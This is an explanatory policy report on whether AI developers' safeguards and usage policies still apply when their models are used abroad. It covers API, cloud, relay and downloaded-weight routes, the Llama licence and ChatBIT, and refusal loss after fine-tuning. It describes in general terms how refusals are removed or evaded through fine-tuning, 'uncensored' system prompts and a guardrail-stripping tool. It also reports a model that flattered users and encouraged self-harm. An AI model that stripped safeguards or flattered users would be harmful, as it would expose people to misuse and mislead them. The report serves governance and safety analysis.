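# Whether developers' usage policies and safety measures follow AI models used abroad

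## What can travel with an AI model, and by which routes

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable AI models, and people in nearly every country use them. As safety measures, these developers train their models to decline certain requests, write rules about what customers may do with them, and watch for people who break the rules so they can close their accounts. Whether such a measure still works abroad depends more on how people get access to the model than on which country they are in. A hospital in Nairobi may send its questions to a developer's server in Oregon, where the developer can block a question or cut off the hospital's access. If the hospital instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machine, the developer will probably never learn that the hospital is using it.

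### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, a model learns its weights during training, and they determine what output it gives for a given input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change its behaviour by changing the weights.

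Most users never have a copy of the model file. They send text to a machine that runs the model and get text back, either through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with chosen hosts, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually keep back the training code and data, and that some attach restrictive licences. Someone who is allowed to download a model is therefore not always allowed to use it for every purpose.

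Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, which is why the hospital in Nairobi could adapt a downloaded model to Swahili case notes. Partnership on AI's 2024 analysis, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, says that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API without handing over the weights, and NTIA warned that customers can use this service to get round safeguards too.

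### Four measures and where each one sits

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the American company trains its Claude models in this way to refuse to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. The learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so every copy includes it, and it works without a server or contract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that refusal training is the only measure closed developers normally rely on that continues to apply after the weights are publicly released.

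Refusal training works only if nobody has altered the model much and the model detects that a request is forbidden. Detection can be less reliable abroad. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, many of them spoken in the global South. Users anywhere can also jailbreak a model by wording a forbidden request so that the model complies.

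A usage policy is a contractual set of written rules on what a developer's model may do for its customers. Enforcing it requires someone to notice a breach and have the means to act on it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company, an authorised reseller or another firm's product. Anthropic may agree contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their work. The policy also forbids distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, without the company's authorisation. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is a licence with use restrictions, which NTIA considered hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues add that the original restrictions do not reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered version of a model to a hosting platform.

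Classifiers and misuse monitoring run on the server. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers as they pass and can block them, so it must sit in the path of the traffic. Monitoring looks for forbidden use in the records afterwards, so it also requires someone to store the traffic for a while. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries by account, which can expose conduct that looks wrong only in the aggregate. Under zero data retention, the provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them, which leaves classifiers working but removes most of the material for later monitoring. A developer can publish a classifier alongside downloadable weights, but users can trivially switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

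Whoever controls access to the running copy of a model can update it or cut a user off. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could publish a better version, but nobody would have to install it.

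### Five routes, and one request sent down each

Suppose an officer in a provincial police department gives the model a spreadsheet of public social media posts, with times and places, and asks it to sort them by author and list where each person was on each day. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data that someone has already collected. That prohibition comes from the developer; the law where the officer works may well permit the task, and the department may think of it as public safety. Suppose also that the model does not refuse, which is plausible because the task looks clerical and nothing in the wording suggests harm.

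On the developer's own API, the spreadsheet goes to a server that the developer runs, where a classifier may or may not catch it. If the same account sends forty such spreadsheets in a month, monitoring can reveal the pattern, and Anthropic can then warn the customer or slow, suspend or close the account. These measures depend on the developer having built detection for this kind of misuse and keeping the records.

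A request made through a cloud company goes to that company's servers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS generally keeps all traffic to the models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS staff may review what a classifier flags, but AWS does not share the retained material with the model's developer. It can suspend customers who break the developer's policy. An April 2026 version of the page allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier statistics with developers, which would indicate possible misuse without identifying the customer. The officer therefore uses the same model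 under much the same rules, but AWS, rather than the developer, decides whether anyone reviews that use.

An in-country installation puts a closed model on machines inside the importing country, often for data residency, a promise to store data, and sometimes to process it, within a given territory. If the developer or a cloud company still runs those machines, the officer's request is subject to roughly the same safeguards as on that company's servers elsewhere, though the contract may limit what the company can record. In a disconnected deployment, the machines have no link to the developer, and the operator, who could be the police department itself, decides whether the classifiers run and who reads the logs. The contract still forbids the tracking, but the developer would have to hear of it from an auditor or a journalist. The operator also physically holds the weights. Tse and colleagues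 describe encryption methods that would let a model run or change only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models.

A relay server, known in China as a transfer station, is a middleman's machine that forwards many users' requests through pooled accounts. Anthropic bans unauthorised reselling and proxying, and bans providing access in violation of its list of supported regions. The officer's spreadsheet still reaches the developer's server, so refusal training and classifiers work as usual. The usage policy also formally covers the officer, who may never have seen it. Monitoring is harder, because forty spreadsheets from one department may be spread across a dozen accounts, each full of strangers' homework and programming questions. If the developer closes an account, everyone who shares it loses that connection, but the relay's owner can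 move them to another.

With downloaded weights, the request never leaves the department. Refusal training is the only one of the developer's measures that could still block it, and it has already failed to do so. A licence may forbid the tracking, but the developer can't see the breach and has no account to close. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary, because developers can no longer withdraw access or monitor use after it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't affect copies that people already have.

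The following table shows what one would expect from each route's design alone. It separates connected from disconnected installations because the lack of a connection changes most of the answers.

| Route | Refusal training | Usage policy | Classifiers and monitoring | Update or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Works | Binds the customer; developer enforces it | Developer runs both | Developer can do either at once |
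| Cloud company | Works | Binds the customer; cloud company enforces it | Cloud company runs both; developer sees little | Cloud company can suspend users; developer supplies new versions |
| In-country, connected | Works | Binds the customer, on terms that may differ | Whoever runs the server, within agreed limits on records | Whoever runs the server |
| In-country, disconnected | Works while the operator leaves the weights alone | Binds the operator; developer cannot see breaches | Only if the operator runs them | Only with the operator's cooperation |
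| Relay server | Works | Relay breaks it; end user may not know it | Both run, but pooled accounts hide who is asking | Updates reach everyone; a cut-off hits the account, not the person |
| Downloaded weights | Works until someone trains it away | At most a licence, hard to enforce | None, unless the user adds them | None over existing copies |

In the refusal column, "works" means only that the training is present and active. The developer chose what the model refuses, and an importer may find some of those refusals useless or objectionable.

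### Inherited, removed or lost by accident

An importer inherits a safety measure when it arrives with the model and keeps working without further effort, as refusal training does in an unmodified download. If a model abroad answers a request that its developer wanted it to refuse, somebody may have removed the safeguards. But an inherited refusal may also have failed, as with the police spreadsheet, or the developer may have relied on a classifier that stayed on its own server.

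Deliberate removal usually means fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so most users need no skill and can download one of these. Developers are working on refusals that are harder to train away, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make removal require more work. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Removing refusals is then not enough, and an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge.

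A model can also lose its refusals by accident, which looks the same from outside as deliberate removal. Tse and colleagues note research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals. The hospital that trains a model on Swahili case notes could end up with one that refuses less than the original did, and would not know unless it tested for this. Partnership on AI argues that policy should treat recklessness and malice separately. The remedies do differ, because warnings, test kits and a replacement classifier would help the hospital but would not stop someone who wants the refusals gone.

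### How far downloadable models trail closed ones

How much capability an importer gives up by downloading a model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the best existing models could be larger. The gap also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*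 (Barry) found a wider one in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

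## Meta's Llama licence and its use by Chinese military researchers

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama models and relied on a licence to prohibit certain uses, including military ones. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Llama. Two of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

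### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model for analysing publicly available military information. The researchers thought existing chatbots invented too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on them. Three of the researchers worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and one at each of two institutes of the military academy.

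The researchers compared ChatBIT's answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that another group had made from Llama. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These scores are weak evidence of military value, because an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the crucial fact wrong. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives Vicuna's performance as about 90 percent of GPT-4's, but a Tom's Hardware headline attributed that figure to ChatBIT.

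Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on ChatBIT for Reuters on 1 November 2024. They could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers' paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Its developers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

There is some doubt about which version of Llama the researchers used, and Meta's terms changed between versions. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The Llama 2 licence dates from July of that year. The abstract of the Chinese paper names "LLaMA-13B", the spelling Meta used for the first generation. If the abstract is right, the researchers started from a model that Meta had offered only for research and non-commercial use. Its weights soon spread through unofficial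 copies, so the researchers may never have agreed to a licence.

Cheung found several similar projects. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised scores in a simulation by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police researchers studied Llama-based models for summarising incident reports and deciding which calls to answer first. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) later judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on generative AI models, including foreign ones.

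The police projects may not have broken Meta's rules. Meta's policy forbids processing sensitive personal information without the rights and consents "required by applicable laws", so a police force could argue that it complies if its country's law authorises the work.

### What Meta said and what it could do

Meta's terms forbade using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, said that 100,000 records was very little training data compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used for other models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Her comparison leaves out Llama's expensive original training, which Meta had paid for.

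Meta had no account to close, whereas Microsoft could later cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its cloud services. According to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta had earlier sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of the first Llama, in March 2023, but eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

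Three days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed American national security agencies to use Llama. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence still prohibited military applications. Meta later extended the permission to allied governments. From then on, Llama's terms allowed military use by some countries but not others. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, cites the change as an example of Western companies appearing to ignore the ethical principles they profess.

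Meta has kept custom terms on its more recent open releases, Llama 3 and Llama 4, but Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro have since overtaken both models.

### How a licence on weights reaches a user abroad

Users accept Llama's licence when they download the model, and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the files. California courts hear disputes under California law. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, examined how American courts would treat such terms and found problems at almost every stage.

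The easiest part of enforcing the Llama licence is showing that a user accepted it. Most American courts enforce online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and users must click to agree on Meta's official download page. But someone who downloads a copy that another user uploaded without the terms has not agreed to them. In a related case in January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting public pages, because Bright Data could reach those pages without logging in to an account.

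The duty to pass the licence on is weaker, because a contract binds only the parties to it. If the academy gave ChatBIT to an arms manufacturer without Meta's licence, Meta might have a claim against the academy, but it would have no contract with the manufacturer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports a further objection to licences with use restrictions, that licensees need not enforce the restrictions against the next user and the developer cannot sue that user.

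Copyright would close this gap, since it binds even people who never agreed to the licence. Open-source software licences depend on it. The owner allows copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies without meeting them infringes the copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which weights arguably are.

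Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that few people could read. Henderson and Lemley answer this objection by noting that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote by hand, whereas model weights have no human-written original. They cite scholars who see similar difficulties in Canadian and European Union law. Later writers have mostly agreed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent but describes copyright in weights as unlikely, and McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, treats contracts as the AI industry's workaround.

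Terminating the licence is a much weaker remedy if Meta has no copyright in the weights. A copyright owner can withdraw permission and then sue anyone who keeps copying. Without copyright, Meta can enforce only the user's promise to delete the weights, and it has no way to check whether the user has deleted them.

Relying on contract alone brings a further problem, which choosing California law does not avoid. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and this can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Courts disagree about how far preemption affects contracts. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 ruling under which a contract nearly always survives because it requires agreement, which copyright does not. Others are stricter. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims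 that X Corp., the owner of the social network X, had brought against Bright Data, partly because X Corp. was using its terms to build a private copyright system.

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training rival models are the most likely to fail. By their reasoning, a ban on military use should be less likely to fail, because it restricts what people do with the model rather than who may copy it, and a court may find that it serves a public purpose.

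Even if Meta won, it would struggle to enforce a California judgment against a research arm of the Chinese army. The academy could plead sovereign immunity, and its assets are presumably in China. Meta would also find it hard to quantify its losses. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, at home or abroad. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. That makes sense for crimes that most countries recognise, but it would not help Meta here, because China is very unlikely to outlaw its own army's chatbot.

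### Licences with and without use restrictions

Many developers no longer try to restrict how their models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). These licences cannot forbid use in the military or any other field, because the accepted definition of open source rules that out. The technology blog tianpan.co (2026) listed recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as having such licences in May 2026.

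| Models | Licence | Restrictions on use | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Yes, including military use, espionage and weapons, with exceptions for the US and allied governments | Services with more than 700 million users need separate permission |
| Gemma 1 to 3 (Google) | Google's own | Yes, a list of prohibited uses | Anyone passing the model on must pass on the restrictions |
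| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the licence and notices |
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None | Keep the licence text |
| Qwen, recent text models (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the licence and notices |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Modified MIT | None | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |

A PLA researcher choosing a base model today could therefore use DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, whose licences don't prohibit military use. These models also avoid a weakness that Chinese researchers complained of in Llama, which was trained on too little Chinese text. The licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss would also permit military use.

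### What outsiders can see of self-hosted models

ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper. People who run a downloaded model privately are much harder to find, but some of them leave their machines open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days looking for computers that run Ollama, a free program for using downloaded models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

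*Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, counts 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a stable core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Roughly 30 percent of the hosts were in China and 20 percent in the United States, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026). The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea and India among the other leading countries.

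Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. Meta and Google attach lists of forbidden uses to their models, but neither can see how the models are used on these hosts. The person who set up a host may have accepted a licence, but anyone else who finds the host can use the model without seeing one.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" system prompts, or standing instructions that tell the model to drop its safeguards. The true number must be higher, because the researchers could read system prompts for only about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5 percent of the prompts they could read might enable harmful activity. That share can be higher than the count of 201 suggests because a prompt can set a model up to write scam emails without mentioning safeguards.

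Prompts also don't show whether someone has trained refusals out of the weights. The scan covered only one program and only machines left exposed, so it would miss a military system behind a firewall. A host's location doesn't reliably show who uses it, because an open server in Virginia can answer requests from any country. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method.

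### Why developers still write use restrictions

A licence can influence people even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may obey doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit, and that developers can use terms to signal what they disapprove of. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts. AI researchers seem to take such terms seriously. One reportedly left Google because he believed it had trained a model on GPT-4's output, though Google denied having done so.

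Meta's exception for American agencies also suggests that the ban on military use had some effect, since Meta would have had little reason to change the licence if American defence contractors had been ignoring it. The ban probably held back these contractors more than it did the PLA, because they have lawyers, as well as assets and government business they could lose.

However, large companies do not always comply with licences. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two cases from March 2026. The American coding company Cursor released a product built on Kimi K2.5 without crediting Moonshot, and the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the MIT licence file. Complying would have taken either company almost no effort. Outsiders noticed both times, which gives some support to the idea that the risk to a company's reputation can partly replace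 enforcement by courts, at least when the product is public. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, partly blames cloud companies that offer open models as a service, since their customers take on the licence's obligations but may never see the licence.

Restrictions can also deter good-faith researchers. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to circumvent or remove safety measures and make no exception for research. A university that wants to test how easily Llama's refusals can be removed has to consider that clause, while someone who just wants to remove them can ignore it. Henderson and Lemley also worry that governments will rely on licences to prevent misuse. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited Llama 2's ban on certain high-risk uses as one of its safeguards.

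Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters after the Ollama scan that developers cannot be held responsible for every misuse of a released model. She thinks they still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and to provide tools and guidance against it, especially because some countries are much less able than others to enforce their own rules. Meta declined to discuss its responsibility for such abuse and referred Reuters to its protection tools and responsible-use guide for Llama developers.

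## What happens to refusals when importers adapt a downloaded model

ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned Llama for military work. Many importers with civilian aims also fine-tune foreign models, often because the originals handle their languages poorly. The adapted model may refuse more or fewer requests than the original.

### How AI Singapore builds SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a research programme funded by the Singaporean government, publishes SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of free language models for the region. It makes them by retraining foreign open-weight models. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists four of these foreign models: Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus.

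Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (*SEA-LION*, 2025) made two third-generation models from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They first trained each on another 200 billion tokens, 55 percent in Southeast Asian languages and the rest in English and code. This improved the models' command of the region's languages but made the Llama version worse at following instructions. The team then trained both models on about 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, and on examples of the kind of answer users prefer.

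Between these steps they merged models, combining the weights of several related models into one. They merged back in Meta's and Google's own instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, among others, to recover abilities that the retraining had damaged. Merging probably brought back some refusals too, since Meta and Google had trained those versions to refuse, but the team reported no test of this. Its benchmarks cover language, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

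The adapted models may no longer carry the original use restrictions. Ng and colleagues announce an MIT licence so that everyone can use the models "without restrictions", although the Llama and Gemma licences require users to pass their restrictions on.

Later versions of SEA-LION differ in how far they depart from the original. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper about another Southeast Asian model, AI Singapore trained the Gemma-based fourth-generation version on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages, and the Qwen-based one on about 100 billion in seven. For a version last updated in May 2026, AI Singapore started from Qwen3.6-27B and trained it by distillation from a much larger Qwen model on regional examples.

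AI Singapore warns on the information page for that version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do their own safety fine-tuning. It also says it did not test the model against adversarial prompts. It gives the same warning for an earlier model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*.

The warning seems to mean that AI Singapore added no safety training. The refusals Alibaba trained may well have survived, because Alibaba made both the starting model and the larger model that this SEA-LION was trained to imitate. But a ministry that deploys it has no safety test results to rely on, because any safety tests Alibaba ran were on different weights.

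### How SEA-LION compares with its base models

AI Singapore evaluates its models with a regional test suite called SEA-HELM. The tasks listed for the May 2026 model include recognising toxic text, which is a different skill from declining to write it. *SEA-HELM* (2025) describes a high score on the suite's safety tests as necessary but not sufficient for safe use, because no test can list every kind of unsafe answer.

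*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at AI Singapore, comes closest to comparing refusals. Its test set covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages and has three parts. The first contains harmless and harmful general prompts from English benchmarks, which were machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers. For the second, native speakers wrote their own prompts about local places, customs and public figures. The third consists of requests for content that encourages things people in a given country should not do. The researchers ran all three parts on SEA-LION models and several of the models those derive from, and used other AI models to judge whether each answer was safe.

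| Model | General prompts, English | General prompts, regional languages | Locally written prompts, regional languages | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.9% | 91.8% | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| SEA-LION v3 9B, from Gemma 2 | 94.1% | 90.1% | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 82.9% |
| SEA-LION v3 70B, from Llama | 96.3% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 84.7% | 90.2% |
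| SEA-LION v4 27B, from Gemma 3 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

The share of safe answers rose clearly in the version based on Llama. The third-generation Gemma version gave slightly fewer safe answers to general prompts but more to local ones. The fourth-generation version averaged about a point below Gemma 3. Extensive retraining therefore did not destroy these models' safety behaviour, and in one case it may have improved it substantially.

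However, a safe answer is not always a refusal, because a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly and about half of the prompts were harmless to begin with. Tasawong and colleagues also counted how often each model answered instead of refusing, but they print identical figures for three different models, probably by mistake, so those figures don't reliably show how often each model refused. Another weakness is that Gemma 3 judged the answers to local prompts in regional languages, including its own answers and those of the SEA-LION model derived from it.

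The researchers did not test any Qwen-based SEA-LION model, the kind that comes with the safety warning. Apparently, no published test has yet directly compared refusals in a SEA-LION model with refusals in its base model.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the new data more likely. If the data consists of translations, case notes or solved programming problems, every example shows the model complying with a request. Training on such data does nothing to preserve refusals and can overwrite them, just as training in Singapore overwrote some of Llama's ability to follow instructions.

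In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it comply with more harmful requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reviews several explanations that researchers have proposed since. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to open with "I can't help with that" may stop refusing once fine-tuning teaches it to start every answer helpfully. Another explanation is that the new data resembles the original safety training data, so learning from it disturbs what the model learned in that training.

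Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior in unexpected ways. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure computer code.

### Publicly shared fine-tunes compared with their originals

It is harder to say how much safety fine-tuned models lose in practice, because most studies test models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested models that other people had made and shared. They started with about 2,700 models derived from four popular originals, identified in a survey of small text models on Hugging Face. They narrowed the list by keyword, had a language model score how well each model's page documented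 its task, method, data and safety, and made the final choice by hand.

The study tested eleven fine-tunes, seven of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. It used public benchmarks to score each model from 0 to 100 on four scales, where higher is better. The safety scale measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and the cyber scale measures how well it resists requests for help with computer attacks. The other two measure whether a model answers harmless requests that look suspicious and how capable it is overall.

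Eight of the eleven fine-tunes scored lower on safety than the original. Han and Takahashi report that the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 on cyber. These averages are somewhat misleading because they include Meta's raw Llama model, which is an earlier stage of the original rather than a fine-tune of it. Without the raw model, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. On cyber, one fine-tune, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 29.9 points, while the other six Llama fine-tunes improved on average.

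The four Qwen fine-tunes scored slightly better on safety than the original on average, but individual models varied widely. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points. A model trained to operate other software gained 18.5, but it also rejected far more harmless requests, and its score for handling them fell by 29.7 points. All four rejected more harmless requests than the original did. Most of the eleven fine-tunes also lost general ability, and a model that has become worse at following instructions may look safer simply because it fails to carry out harmful requests.

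The makers' intentions poorly predicted how the models' safety scores changed. A copy of Llama from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals lost 1.9 points on safety, and a Qwen model that someone had trained on harmful data lost 2.7. The programming model, whose name suggests an ordinary purpose, lost much more. Vikhr-Instruct, a Russian-language model and so the closest in this group to SEA-LION, scored 6.2 points higher on safety than the original Llama.

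These results can't show how often a randomly downloaded model has lost its refusals. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, which probably favours careful makers, but they also deliberately included some unsafe ones, which skews the average in the opposite direction. The models are also far smaller than those that national programmes adapt. The researchers also tested a few models with 8 and 27 billion weights, but their main results come from the small ones.

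Han and Takahashi also offer a repair for importers who have lost refusals by accident. They use the original model to calculate a small change to the weights that strengthens refusals, then add it to any fine-tune of that original without further training. In the Llama group, the repair raised safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. It also raised the Qwen group's safety above the original's, but with a sharper trade-off against general ability and the willingness to answer harmless requests. Whoever runs the model can remove the repair, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that it withstands attackers who adapt to it.

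### Deliberate removal

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published a test of models whose refusals people had deliberately removed. The Irish Times' reprint of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had declined. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

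The story doesn't report how many questions were asked or how often the altered models complied, and it doesn't establish that the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous. But the test shows that removing refusals no longer takes much skill. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

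Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses open models before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. By both accounts, the main check comes before release, which makes sense if refusals offer so little protection afterwards.

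Bengio and colleagues had similarly judged in November 2025 that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". Developers had tried to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge, but other researchers reversed the unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looked more robust. Moonshot later did this with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

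Some people remove refusals for reasons that many importers would defend. Companies outside China have trained political censorship out of DeepSeek's R1, for instance.

### Refusals in the importer's languages

A model can also refuse less often abroad even when nobody has changed its weights, because developers have concentrated their safety training and testing on English. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.9 percent of general prompts safely in English and 83.6 percent in the Southeast Asian languages. Gemma 2's rate fell by about four percentage points.

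The closed models' scores hardly changed on the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 98.9 to 98.4 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 97.4 to 97.2. Users reached these models through an API, so the figures may partly reflect filters on the companies' servers. The open-weight Gemma 3 did slightly better in the regional languages than in English, which suggests that good training can close the gap in downloadable models too. Developers have since replaced all these models with newer ones.

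Both kinds of model had more trouble with locally written prompts. GPT-4.1 fell from 86.7 percent in English to 81.8 in the regional languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92.2 to 87.1, and Llama 3.1 from 83.2 to 70.9. Part of these drops may be an artefact, because one AI model judged the English answers and a different one judged the rest. For the general prompts, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers in every language, but it recognises harmful answers much less reliably in Burmese than in English, so the true gap on those prompts could be wider than measured.

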